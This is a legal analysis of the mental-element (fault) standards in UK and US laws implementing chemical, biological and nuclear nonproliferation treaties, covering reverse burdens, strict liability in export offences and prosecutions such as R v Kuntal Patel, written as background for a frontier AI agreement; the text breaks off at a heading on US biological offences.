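# Fault standards in national laws implementing weapons nonproliferation treaties, and what they imply for a frontier AI agreement

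## What the treaties require and what they leave open about fault

A fault standard is what the prosecution must prove about an accused person's state of mind, or about the care that person took, to secure a conviction. Lawyers also call it the mental element, or mens rea. The standard is familiar for old crimes such as theft, where someone who takes another person's coat believing it is her own is not guilty. It is less settled for crimes that states create to carry out arms control treaties. A state that joins such a treaty promises to ban certain conduct by private persons as well as by its own armed forces. It keeps that promise through an implementing law, the national statute that turns the treaty's prohibitions into offences. The treaty defines the prohibited conduct, but the national legislature decides what an offender must have known or intended.

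Three instruments created most of these offences. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are treaties that bind the states that joined them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, binds every UN member. An international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) would raise the same question about fault once it required states to punish private persons, and the weapons laws show how legislatures have answered that question over decades.

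### The three obligations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed clause, Article VII. The convention's administering body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), quotes the article's first two paragraphs in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). They oblige each state to "prohibit natural and legal persons" (individuals and companies) from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. This duty applies in the state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction, and it includes "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". The state must also extend this legislation to its own nationals' conduct anywhere in the world. That last duty covers only individuals, so a state need not extend the legislation to its companies' conduct abroad.

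The article does not specify whether the offender must have known what he was doing. Neither does Article I, which forbids activities ranging from developing and producing chemical weapons to transferring them and assisting anyone "in any way", but does not attach "knowingly" or "intentionally" to any of the verbs. Even the word "penal" is loose, since the OPCW interpreted it in 1998 as allowing either criminal or administrative sanctions. Diplomats did write a fault standard into another treaty of the same decade. The convention on terrorist bombings, which opened for signature in January 1998 and whose definition of a lethal device includes toxic chemicals, applies to a person who acts "unlawfully and intentionally".

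Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is shorter and vaguer. It requires each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" activities such as developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control (quoted in Bauer 2013, *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union*). CBW Events, a reporting project on chemical and biological weapons, contrasts this promise to act with Articles I and III, which are promises not to do something. But Article IV does not mention crimes, penalties or fault. The word "prevent" arguably favours a low fault standard, since a law that punishes only deliberate weapon-makers does little about a laboratory that carelessly lets a pathogen out. A state can reply that licences and inspections prevent carelessness well enough, and the text gives no basis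 for rejecting that reply.

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 obliges all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against any non-state actor who makes, acquires, possesses, develops, transports, transfers or uses the weapons, and against those who attempt, assist or finance such acts. It adds "in particular for terrorist purposes", but "in particular" only emphasises that purpose, so a state that required proof of it in every case would cover less than the paragraph demands. Paragraph 3(d) requires export and trans-shipment controls. According to UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, an explainer from the UN's crime and justice research institute, this duty binds states whether or not they belong to any of the export control groups. Paragraph 3(d) also calls for "appropriate criminal or civil penalties", so a country can comply by fining every exporter who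 lacks a licence, however innocent, or by jailing only those who broke the law on purpose.

Bauer, who focused on penalties more than fault, found no international legal standard for punishing export control or proliferation offences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, does not mention enforcement or penalties, and the four groups of supplier states that coordinate export controls had issued no guidance on them. As a result, the consequences of an export control breach in 2013 ranged from a compulsory training course in South Korea to the death penalty in Malaysia for a breach that led to a death. She also noted that EU member states defined negligence and intent differently.

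The texts arguably set outer limits on the fault standard, though the range between them is very wide. Article VII requires a ban on "any activity" the convention forbids, and a law that convicted only those who wanted people to die would let most suppliers go. Such a law would hardly be "effective" in the sense of Resolution 1540 either. But Article VII separates the ban from the penal legislation that backs it, and a legislature may read that as permission to make the crime narrower than the ban. There is also a limit on how strict the law can be. The OPCW's 1998 note treats the fair-trial guarantees of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as a normal condition for states to help one another in prosecutions. Those guarantees include the presumption of innocence, which is hard to reconcile with a long prison sentence imposed without any proof of fault.

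### From intention to strict liability

Suppose a trader sells a drum of thiodiglycol to a buyer abroad who wants it to make mustard gas. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes, but it is also a precursor (a chemical ingredient) of mustard gas. In the table below, only the trader's state of mind changes from row to row. Each row describes a trader who would be liable under that row's fault standard but not under a more lenient one.

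| Fault standard | What the prosecution must prove | The trader |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She acted in order to bring about the prohibited result or conduct | She wants the buyer to have mustard gas and ships the drum for that reason |
| Knowledge | She was aware of the facts that make the shipment an offence | She cares only about the price, but the buyer has told her what the drum is for |
| Dolus eventualis | She foresaw the result as possible and accepted it | She suspects a weapons programme and ships anyway, content to let it happen |
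| Recklessness | She consciously took an unjustified risk | She suspects the same, tells herself it will probably be fine, and asks no questions |
| Gross negligence | She seriously failed to take the care the law demands | It never occurs to her to wonder why a "dye works" with no dyeing plant wants the labels removed |
| Negligence | She failed to take that care, seriously or not | She forgets to check the buyer's name against a published warning list |
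| Strict liability | For at least one element of the offence, no fault at all | She checks everything, and forged papers deceive her |

Few commercial suppliers act with the purpose of helping to make weapons, because they usually want money and are indifferent to how their chemicals are used. Many disputes are about knowledge, and the outcome depends on which fact the trader must have known. Bauer recounts the prosecution of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who supplied chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government used against Iraq's Kurds. The courts acquitted him of the genocide charge, which required proof that he knew of a plan to destroy the Kurds as a group, because the judges did not find that proved. They convicted him under the Dutch law on wartime crimes because they found that he knew the chemicals would go into poison gas.

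The border between dolus eventualis and recklessness is the hardest to draw. In both, the trader sees the risk. A court in a civil-law country (one whose criminal law rests on a comprehensive code, as in most of continental Europe) asks whether she reconciled herself to the outcome. A common-law court, in the English tradition, asks whether the risk was unjustified. So a trader who saw the danger but sincerely trusted that nothing would come of it is reckless in the common-law sense, while many civil-law courts would call her merely negligent. Dolus eventualis also counts as a form of intention, so a code that punishes "intentional" transfers covers lower levels of fault than an English-speaking reader would expect.

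Strict liability offences usually still require proof of a mental state for some elements. For example, a statute may require proof that a trader knew she was exporting thiodiglycol, but allow no defence that she did not know it was on the control list.

Two other concepts do not fit on the ladder. A reverse burden makes the accused prove a defence, for instance that she neither knew nor suspected what the drum was for. Her state of mind still decides the case, but she loses if the evidence leaves the court in doubt. Wilfulness, in US export law, concerns whether the accused knew her conduct was illegal. A trader who knows the buyer's plans but honestly believes that her shipment breaks no law has knowledge but lacks wilfulness.

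Even small differences in fault standards can stop one country from helping another. States usually extradite, and often give other legal assistance, only where the conduct is a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. The OPCW warned in 1998 that gaps in national penal laws could block assistance for this reason, and that large differences in penalties could also block it. Its note did not mention fault, but the same reasoning applies. If the trader was only careless, a state that punishes negligence may be unable to get her extradited from a state that punishes only knowing violations.

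### Purpose in the definition of the weapon

The definition of the forbidden weapon already contains part of the mental element before a legislature adds any fault word. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The convention uses this rule, called the general purpose criterion, because no list of substances could define a chemical weapon when industry uses many of the same substances every day. The Biological Weapons Convention has its own version, which covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

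The two treaties use different words that bear on fault. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "intended", which refers to a person's state of mind. The Biological Weapons Convention uses "justification", which allows an outside judgement. A court could find, without asking what the owner had in mind, that no peaceful work needs forty litres of a given toxin. The chemical rule also has an outside test, because it requires types and quantities to match the purpose. Under either treaty, then, a sincere peaceful purpose may not protect someone who holds far more than that purpose needs, such as a trader who plans to dye cloth but has many times the thiodiglycol required.

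The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose but does not settle whose intention counts. Suppose a trader sells a drum of solvent for dyeing, and the buyer intends to make poison gas with it. If the purpose of whoever holds the drum decides, the solvent became a weapon only once the buyer had it, so the trader never transferred a weapon, though she may have assisted him. If the purpose for which the buyer ordered it decides, she did transfer a chemical weapon, and whether she committed a crime depends on the fault standard. Strict liability as to the buyer's purpose would make her guilty of one of the most serious offences in law for selling dye solvent in good faith, which gives a legislature a strong reason to require knowledge of that purpose.

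Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, but the treaty does not assign the burden of proof. A legislature that copies this definition into its criminal code has to decide whether the prosecutor must prove a prohibited purpose or the accused must prove a permitted one. That choice can matter as much as whether the offense requires knowledge or only recklessness.

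Export offences mostly lack this built-in purpose. The seller of a listed chemical needs a licence whatever the chemical is for, so if the statute adds no fault word, the offence may have no mental element. Catch-all controls fall in between. They require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a weapons end-use or is told of one by the authorities. Under the EU's 2009 regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), as Bauer describes it, an exporter who was aware of a weapons end-use had to inform the authorities, and member states could extend that duty to an exporter who only had reason to believe there was one. Here the exporter's state of mind determines whether she has a duty, and a second question about her state of mind arises if she breaches it.

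### When the statute names no standard

Many implementing laws follow the treaties closely, and some, like the treaties, do not specify a fault standard. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) found that some states had passed a single comprehensive act, some had amended several existing laws, and others had incorporated the whole text of the convention into national law. A country that incorporates the whole text adopts prohibitions that do not mention fault. Its courts must then apply a general rule of criminal law, which differs between the two main legal traditions.

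Civil-law criminal codes typically open with a general part that governs every offence, including those in separate statutes. A common rule in that part, found in German and French versions, is that serious offences require intention unless the law expressly extends them to negligence. So if a statute creates a serious offence without mentioning fault, a trader who was merely careless is not guilty of it. A trader who accepted the risk is still guilty if the country's courts treat such acceptance (dolus eventualis) as intention. Minor regulatory offences often follow a looser rule.

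Common-law courts presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind even where the statute does not say so. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), a case about builders who departed from approved plans, the Privy Council set out when this presumption can be displaced. The presumption is particularly strong where the offence is "truly criminal" in character. A statute can displace it only clearly or by necessary implication, and only if the statute deals with a matter of social concern such as public safety. Even then, strict liability must help achieve the statute's aims by making people more careful.

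Under this test, a weapons statute that doesn't mention fault could require it for some offences and not for others. Transferring a chemical weapon, which can carry a life sentence, looks truly criminal. A judge would almost certainly read in a mental element, though whether recklessness would be enough, or only knowledge, may stay uncertain until a case arises. Shipping a listed precursor without a licence looks more like a breach of safety regulations in a trade whose members know that rules apply to them. When export laws don't mention fault, a careless trader can therefore be acquitted in Europe, while a careful one can be convicted in a common-law country.

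### What the official counts record

Most states now have a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1998, only 40 of the 119 member states had told the OPCW about their measures. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2022) counted 158 of 193 states with laws, including 122 whose laws covered all the "initial measures", the minimum that every member needs. By 31 July 2025, the figures had risen to 166 and 130, according to the 2025 *Overview*. In the latest count, from a note by the Director-General of 5 March 2026, 131 states cover all the initial measures, 36 cover some, and 26 have no law or have not reported one (OPCW, 2026).

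These figures are based on states' own reports. In 2025, 136 states answered the OPCW's questionnaire, and the OPCW generally carried over the earlier status of the others. The details are less reassuring than the totals, since only 139 states reported that their law fully defines "purposes not prohibited", and 132 that their penal law fully covers offences committed abroad. The definition of "purposes not prohibited" is the part of the general purpose criterion that determines whether a chemical such as a dye solvent counts as a weapon.

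None of the counts records fault. The seven initial measures are definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over conduct abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority to deal with the OPCW. A law satisfies the item on penalties whether it punishes only intentional violations or also negligent ones, such as a trader forgetting to check a list. The OPCW's 2001 survey sorted extracts from national laws under eighteen topics, and the mental element was not one of them. For Resolution 1540, UNICRI lists sixteen headings for border and export controls in the UN's matrix of national measures. These include catch-all clauses, but none covers fault. For the Biological Weapons Convention, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs offers a guide for national officials, UNODA (2023), which has no formal status and adds no obligations to the treaty.

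By July 2025, 159 states had sent the OPCW the text of some or all of their implementing measures, so a count of fault standards could draw on those texts.

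## United Kingdom: different fault standards for chemical, biological, nuclear and export offences

The UK Parliament passed separate statutes for biological weapons in 1974, chemical weapons in 1996 and nuclear weapons in 2001. For unlicensed exports, prosecutors mainly use a 1979 customs act. The statutes treat the accused's state of mind differently, so a jury with the same doubts about what a courier knew might have to acquit him under one and convict him under another.

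### Chemical weapons

Section 2 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 prohibits five acts: using a chemical weapon, developing or producing one, possessing one, taking part in its transfer, and making military preparations intending to use one. All five carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Transfer includes buying, selling, lending and giving, signing a contract to buy or sell, and arranging for other people to do these things, so a broker who never handles the weapon can commit the offence.

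Only the offence of military preparations explicitly requires intention for the act itself. For development, production, possession and transfer, the mental element is part of the definition of the weapon. An object is not a chemical weapon if the person acts "with the intention that the object will be used only for permitted purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves open whose intention counts, but under this British definition it is the intention of the accused. A trader who sells thiodiglycol believing that the buyer will dye cloth with it has not transferred a chemical weapon, whatever the buyer is planning. For the offence of using a weapon, the definition depends on the purpose of the use itself.

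A trader who doesn't care is in a worse position. The prosecution can prove fault by showing that she lacked the intention that the buyer use the solvent only for permitted purposes, without showing that she wanted him to make mustard gas. A jury could well find that she lacked that intention if she suspected a weapons programme and shipped anyway.

The Act also requires courts to consider the types and quantities of the objects when they decide what the accused intended. The convention makes it a separate condition that the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose, but the Act treats them as evidence of intention. A dyer with ten times the solvent he needs would be acquitted if the jury believed his explanation, though the quantity would probably make them doubt it.

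The permitted-purposes rule does not specify who must prove the purpose. Parliament put the burden on the accused in subsection (6) with the words "it is a defence for the accused to prove", but it used no such words here. The natural reading is that the prosecution must prove the object was a weapon, including that the accused lacked an innocent intention. The House of Lords, then the highest court, took a similar approach to drugs in *R v Hunt* (1987). The law exempted weak morphine mixtures from the ban on possession, and the judges held that the prosecution had to prove the defendant's mixture was not exempt.

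Subsection (6) contains the reverse burden, in wording that some other countries have copied. A person accused of use, possession or transfer has a defence if he proves that he "neither knew nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" that he was dealing with a chemical weapon. He also has a defence if he proves that he knew or suspected, but took all reasonable steps to tell the police or the government as soon as he reasonably could.

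The first defence matters most to people who do not know what they are holding, because the permitted-purposes rule already protects sellers who believe in a peaceful use. A courier carrying a sealed drum, for example, has no intention about how anyone will use the contents, so he cannot rely on that rule. He must persuade the jury that, more likely than not, he had no suspicion and no reason for any. The second requirement makes this a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the accused, so a courier who suspected nothing but missed obvious warning signs could face a life sentence.

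The ignorance defence in subsection (6) does not cover development or production, possibly because people who make something usually know what they are making. The prosecution must prove that the accused developed or produced the object without intending only permitted uses, but the Act does not expressly require him to have known what the object was. A chemist who accidentally makes a nerve agent has no intention about its use, permitted or otherwise, so on a literal reading he has produced a chemical weapon. A prosecutor could add that Parliament provided the defence for three other acts but not for production.

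That argument would probably fail because of the *Gammon* presumption of a guilty mind, which is particularly strong for an offence this serious. Subsection (7) also preserves any defence that exists independently of subsection (6). If a court did read in a requirement of knowledge, the prosecution would have to prove that the chemist knew what he was making. The courier would be worse off, because he would have to prove that he did not know what he was carrying.

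### Nuclear weapons and the lighter burden

Section 47 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 creates a similar set of nuclear offences, also punishable by up to life imprisonment. It has no rule about permitted purposes, since its definition of a nuclear weapon includes a nuclear explosive device "not intended for use as a weapon". Instead, ministers can authorise conduct in advance, and the offences do not apply to acts in an armed conflict.

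The fault standard depends on the act. A person who causes a nuclear explosion is guilty only if they do so "knowingly". A person who helps someone else develop or make a nuclear weapon is guilty if the prosecution proves that they acted "knowing or having reason to believe" that they were helping, so a careless supplier of parts can commit the offence.

For possession and transfer, section 49 provides a defence of ignorance that places a lighter burden on the accused than the chemical one does. The accused must "show" that he did not know, and had no reason to believe, that he was dealing with a nuclear weapon. But the next subsection treats him as having shown this once there is enough evidence to raise the issue, unless the prosecution proves the contrary beyond reasonable doubt. This is an evidential burden, and the accused's own testimony can be enough to meet it. The chemical statute,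 by contrast, places a legal burden on the accused, which means he must persuade the jury.

Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a courier didn't know what was in his drum and had no reason to be suspicious. If he is charged with possessing a chemical weapon, the jury must convict, because he has to show that he is more likely than not innocent. But it must acquit him if the charge is possessing a nuclear weapon, because a 40 percent chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt.

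The defences differ in their test as well as their burden. The courier loses the chemical defence if he had reason to *suspect*, but loses the nuclear one only if he had reason to *believe*, which takes more evidence. A client who paid in cash and refused to give a return address might give him reason to suspect but not to believe.

The lighter burden applies only to the defence of ignorance. Section 49 also has a reporting defence for someone who discovered what he had and promptly told the authorities, but on the section's wording he must prove that defence.

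### Why the burdens differ

The government's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* describe the nuclear defences briefly but do not explain why they place a lighter burden on the defendant. The seriousness of the offences cannot be the reason, because the maximum sentence is the same. The risk of honest mistakes cannot be the reason either, because it is much easier to be wrong about a drum of chemicals than about a nuclear bomb, which would justify a lighter burden for the chemical offences instead.

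The dates of the statutes explain more of the difference. Since *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), English courts have required the prosecution to prove guilt, but they accepted that Parliament could make exceptions. In 1996, a judge had little choice but to apply a clear exception. That changed when the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force in October 2000. The Act brought the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights into domestic law and required courts to interpret statutes compatibly with it where possible.

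In July 2001, the House of Lords considered the Human Rights Act's effect on reverse burdens in *R v Lambert*. Police had caught Lambert with a bag containing two kilograms of cocaine, and he said he had not known what was in it. The drugs statute gave him a defence if he proved that he "neither knew of nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" the relevant fact, wording almost identical to that in the Chemical Weapons Act. Both offences carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A majority of the judges held that a legal burden would be incompatible with the presumption of innocence, and that courts should interpret "prove" as requiring the accused only to raise the issue. Lambert did not benefit from this interpretation because his trial had taken place before the Human Rights Act came into force.

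The nuclear offences became law five months later, on 14 December 2001, with a defence that works the way the judges had said the drugs defence should. The drafters were more likely trying to comply with the Human Rights Act itself than copying *Lambert*, because Parliament had already used very similar wording in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The 2001 Act also amended the Chemical Weapons Act to let customs officials bring prosecutions, but it did not change the older reverse burden. The difference between the chemical and nuclear offences therefore seems to result from timing, and there is little sign that anyone decided chemical suspects deserved less protection.

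A court today might well reduce the burden that the chemical weapons offence places on the defendant, though later cases show that courts don't always do this. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords upheld a reverse burden on people who sell goods with counterfeit trade marks, partly because such traders know the risks of their business and are best placed to explain what they believed. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), it upheld a reverse burden on a motorist accused of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. But in an appeal decided alongside *Sheldrake*, it left only an evidential burden on a man accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, who faced up to ten years in prison.

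These decisions depended on the penalty, how easily the accused could prove the point, and how hard it would be for the prosecution to disprove it. A chemical company that regularly handles toxic substances resembles the trader in *Johnstone*, while the courier with a sealed drum resembles the defendant in *Lambert*. Because section 2(6) covers both with a single rule and a life sentence, *Lambert* seems the closer precedent.

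The case for a reverse burden is that knowledge is hard to prove and the accused is the best witness to it. But it disadvantages people like the courier in the example, whom a jury must convict despite a serious possibility that he is innocent. An evidential burden is a compromise, under which the prosecution must rebut an excuse only if the accused puts it forward with some supporting evidence.

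### Biological weapons: an offence without a fault word

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 is the oldest of the weapons statutes and follows its treaty most closely. Section 1(1) prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. It also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The subsection does not contain "knowingly", "intentionally" or any other fault word, and there is no defence of ignorance.

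Read literally, the offence covers a laboratory technician who keeps a mislabelled vial of toxin in a freezer. The presumption in *Gammon* should protect her. A prosecutor might reply that Parliament knew how to write a fault standard into this statute, because it did so in 2001 when it added subsection (1A). That subsection makes it an offence to transfer an agent or toxin that is likely to be kept or used for non-peaceful purposes, if the person "knows or has reason to believe" that this is so.

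Lord Reid, one of the judges in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), rejected a similar argument in the case of a landlady whose tenants had smoked cannabis without her knowledge. He held that an offence without fault words is not strict merely because other sections of the act contain them. If a court followed him, the prosecution would probably have to prove that the technician knew what she had. The offence that does not mention fault would then have a higher fault standard than the transfer offence, under which a court could convict someone who merely had reason to believe that the toxin was for harmful use.

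Company officers face a lower fault standard. Under section 3, if a company commits the offence and this is "attributable to any negligence" of a director or manager, that person is guilty of the same offence and faces the same maximum sentence. A laboratory director could in theory receive a life sentence for poor supervision. As a safeguard, prosecutions in England and Wales require the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser.

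### The first conviction under the Biological Weapons Act

Nobody was convicted under the 1974 Act until 2 October 2014, when a London jury found Kuntal Patel, a graphic designer, guilty of acquiring abrin, a plant toxin with no known antidote. According to the judge in *R v Kuntal Patel* (Singh, 2014), she had paid a dealer in the United States about £950 in bitcoin through an illicit website. The dealer hid the phial in a scented candle and posted it to a friend of hers, who did not know what it was. When Patel opened the package, she found broken glass, panicked and threw everything in the bin, but she tried to buy more a few weeks later.

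Her state of mind was hardly in dispute on the abrin charges. Before the trial she had pleaded guilty to attempting to obtain abrin on both occasions, and in English law an attempt requires an intention to commit the full offence. She had also used encrypted accounts and lied to the police. On the charge of acquiring abrin, the jury probably had to decide only whether the phial had contained it, since nobody recovered the package. The jury therefore did not need to consider whether someone who acquired a toxin unknowingly would be guilty.

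The findings on her purpose were also limited. The same jury acquitted her of attempted murder, according to *Defendant acquitted of attempted murder in 'Breaking Bad' plot*, which Garden Court Chambers (2014) published on behalf of her barrister. Singh found that she had been "contemplating either suicide or killing your mother" and did not decide which. The online course *National Enforcement of Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, overstates the judge's finding when it says the court established that she meant primarily to poison her mother.

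No one established how much abrin she had received, although the offence depends on "a type and in a quantity" that has no peaceful justification. A private buyer may have no justification for holding any amount of a toxin this dangerous. Singh treated acquiring the substance as inherently serious because Parliament had decided that it should not be in general circulation. He sentenced her to three years, with a concurrent 18 months for the second attempt, taking into account the prolonged abuse she had suffered from her mother, with whom she had since reconciled.

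The meaning of "peaceful purposes" came up again in 2015, when a 16-year-old from the Manchester area stood trial for attempting to buy 10 milligrams of abrin. The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC*, a blog post on the case, noted that the charge used the wording of the treaty's general purpose criterion. Someone who wants a toxin to kill himself is not preparing for war, but he would struggle to describe his purpose as protective or medical. Patel's conviction suggests that suicide is not a peaceful purpose, but it does not settle the point because she may also have intended murder.

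In the same year, prosecutors used the Chemical Weapons Act against another person who had tried to buy a toxin online, Mohammed Ammer Ali. He had ordered ricin from an FBI agent, who sent him a fake. According to The Independent's *Man jailed for trying to buy ricin online*, he said he had not wanted to harm anyone, but a jury convicted him of attempting to possess a chemical weapon and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. The Law Gazette reported that he later failed to get permission to appeal.

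Sellers (2017), in *When is a Chemical Weapon Not a Chemical Weapon?*, used Ali's case to show that the treaty definition is awkward for courts to apply to individuals. The convention permits "other peaceful purposes" without defining them. The British statute adds to the difficulty because its test is whether the accused intended the object to be used *only* for permitted purposes. A man who wants ricin merely to own it may have neither a harmful purpose nor a permitted one.

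Toxins such as abrin and ricin fall under both the biological and the chemical convention, so prosecutors can choose between two statutes for the same purchase. One statute imposes a reverse burden and considers what the buyer intended, while the other specifies no mental element and considers whether there was a justification. The choice probably made little difference to the verdicts in these cases, because both buyers knew what they had ordered, but it would matter much more for a buyer who did not know.

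### Export offences

Traders who supply weapons programmes rarely handle a finished weapon, so they are more likely to be charged under section 68 of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979, which covers exports in breach of any legal prohibition or restriction. The section has two levels of fault. Under subsection (1), the exporter and any agent involved can face a financial penalty, and the goods can be forfeited. The subsection has no fault word, and Bauer describes it as a strict liability offence. The penalty can be up to three times the value of the goods, but the court cannot impose a prison sentence.

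Subsection (2) applies to a person who is "knowingly concerned" in an export, or an attempted one, "with intent to evade" the restriction. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew what was happening and was trying to get round the restriction. Someone who has never heard of a restriction can hardly intend to evade it, so this standard is close to wilfulness in US export law, and an honest mistake about the need for a licence defeats the charge. The Act sets a maximum of seven years in prison for this offence, but a later order modified the penalty for strategic goods. Bauer gave the UK maximum for export control violations in 2013 as ten years, or 14 for nuclear-related ones.

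In 2003, Nigel Griffiths, a trade minister, defended strict liability for certain new offences of supplying goods or technology for weapons of mass destruction. The MP Barry Gardiner had asked why a lack of criminal intent would be no defence. In a written answer published in Hansard (the official record of Parliament), Griffiths argued that the offences were so serious that a supplier should be liable "whether or not there was a deliberate intent to evade the legislation".

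That goes against the usual presumption that a more serious offence needs stronger proof of fault. But the suppliers he described knew, or had been told by the authorities, that the goods were for use in connection with such weapons, which is what triggers a catch-all control. The offence was strict only in that the prosecution did not have to prove intent to evade. A supplier with no knowledge or warning of the end-use would have had no duty to breach.

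The Court of Appeal has also described breaches of the UK's 2003 sanctions order on Iraq as strict liability offences, in a judgment published by The National Archives. The prosecutors in that case were still prepared to allege, if necessary, that the defendants had intended to evade the licence requirement.

### R v A. M. Castle

*R v A. M. Castle* (2001), which Bauer recounts, shows that people in a company can know something without it being possible to prove that knowledge against anyone. A. M. Castle & Co., a British firm that made and sold alloy metals, applied for a licence to export a type of aluminium to Pakistan. The Department of Trade and Industry refused because of the risk that the metal would be used in a weapons of mass destruction programme. The firm shipped it anyway in January 2001.

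Prosecutors looked at three people. A Pakistani company called Tradewell had approached A. M. Khan, a middleman, but he had only introduced the parties and had not exported anything. Lee Nicklin, the salesman, had made the sale, but there was no proof that anyone had shown him the refusal letter, and he was not responsible for the company's decisions. The managing director was responsible for those decisions and had received the official warning, but he had not acted as the exporter.

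Bauer concludes that prosecutors could not charge anyone under subsection (2). The subsection covers anyone knowingly concerned in the export with intent to evade, whether or not they are the exporter, so the managing director's seniority did not in itself prevent a charge against him. The difficulty was probably proving that he knew this shipment was going out and intended it to. The salesman knew about the shipment and the director knew about the refusal, but the offence requires one person to know both facts and intend to evade. A firm could deliberately produce the same result by keeping refusal letters from its sales staff.

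Subsection (1) made all this irrelevant. The company had committed the strict liability offence because the goods had reached a place of export without the necessary licence. It pleaded guilty, and the court fined it £1,000 and ordered it to pay £1,000 in costs. Without strict liability there would have been no conviction. But a penalty this small is unlikely to deter a firm that expects to profit from the sale, and a court has good reason to keep the penalty small when nobody has proved that the firm acted deliberately.

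The outcome was different in 2011, when one person held all the knowledge. A British company director had tried to export electrical switchgear after the authorities refused him a licence for similar items. The court convicted him of knowingly attempting to export restricted goods with intent to evade the restriction, and gave him a 12-month suspended sentence and 250 hours of unpaid work. Bauer concludes that a licence refusal can later serve as proof of knowledge, which gives licensing officials a reason to address the refusal to the people who make the sales. In 2008, a trader who had exported gyrocompasses to Iran through other countries went to prison for 18 months.

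Prosecutors sometimes fail to prove knowledge even against a single defendant. In 2012 they charged a UK-based agent under the customs act over a shipment of carbon fibre bound for Iran. Carbon fibre has uses in nuclear and missile programmes. The exporter was neither British nor in the UK. The agent claimed that the fibre was for tennis rackets, and the court acquitted him. Officials had stopped the shipment before it left the country, and Bauer argues that such a case need not count as a failure if the aim is to prevent proliferation.

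## United States: knowledge for weapons offences, wilfulness for export offences

The US Congress wrote "knowingly" into its main chemical and biological weapons offences, so American courts do not have to supply a fault standard themselves, as a British court would under the Biological Weapons Act. For export crimes, prosecutors must show that the exporter acted "willfully", which is harder to prove. Exporters also face a civil penalty that generally requires no proof of fault, so an honest mistake can cost them a great deal of money but cannot send them to prison.

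### Chemical weapons

Section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibited activities*, 1998) makes it unlawful to "knowingly" develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. It also covers anyone who knowingly helps or induces another person to do so. A court can impose any term of years in prison, and if the offender's action kills someone, the penalty is death or life imprisonment.

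Unlike the British act, the statute has no reverse burden. The prosecution must prove that the courier with the sealed drum knew what was in it, and he is not guilty if he really missed obvious warning signs.

The definition of a chemical weapon follows the convention's general purpose criterion and, like the convention, doesn't specify whose intention counts. The word "knowingly" reduces the legal risk this gap creates for traders. Even if a buyer's secret plan to make mustard gas brought a drum of dye solvent within the definition, the trader who sold it did not know that she was transferring a chemical weapon.

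A trader who suspects the buyer and ships anyway is also harder to convict than she would be in Britain, because an American prosecutor has to prove that she knew about the plan, not just that she suspected it.

Section 229A allows the Attorney General to sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The government must still prove a violation of section 229, including knowledge, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation is more likely than not to have occurred. If the evidence shows a 60 percent chance that the courier knew what was in the drum, he should escape conviction but could have to pay the civil penalty.

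### What the accused must know

In US criminal law, "knowingly" normally means knowing the facts, not the law. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that could fire automatically but said he had not known it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Court said that "knowingly" ordinarily applies to every element that follows it in the sentence.

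On this approach, a person is guilty under section 229 only if he knows that he has the substance and that it is toxic. If the case depends on someone else's prohibited purpose, he probably must know of that purpose too. He does not need to know the chemical's name or that the statute calls it a chemical weapon.

Defendants rarely admit what they knew, so juries infer it from circumstantial evidence such as false labels, payments through third parties, lies to officials or a chemistry degree. Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

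A trader is a borderline case if she suspects a weapons programme but tells herself it will probably be fine and asks no questions. A jury could find that she was wilfully blind if she told the buyer not to put his plans in writing. If she only failed to ask, she was probably just reckless, and the jury should acquit her.

### Two levels of biological offence

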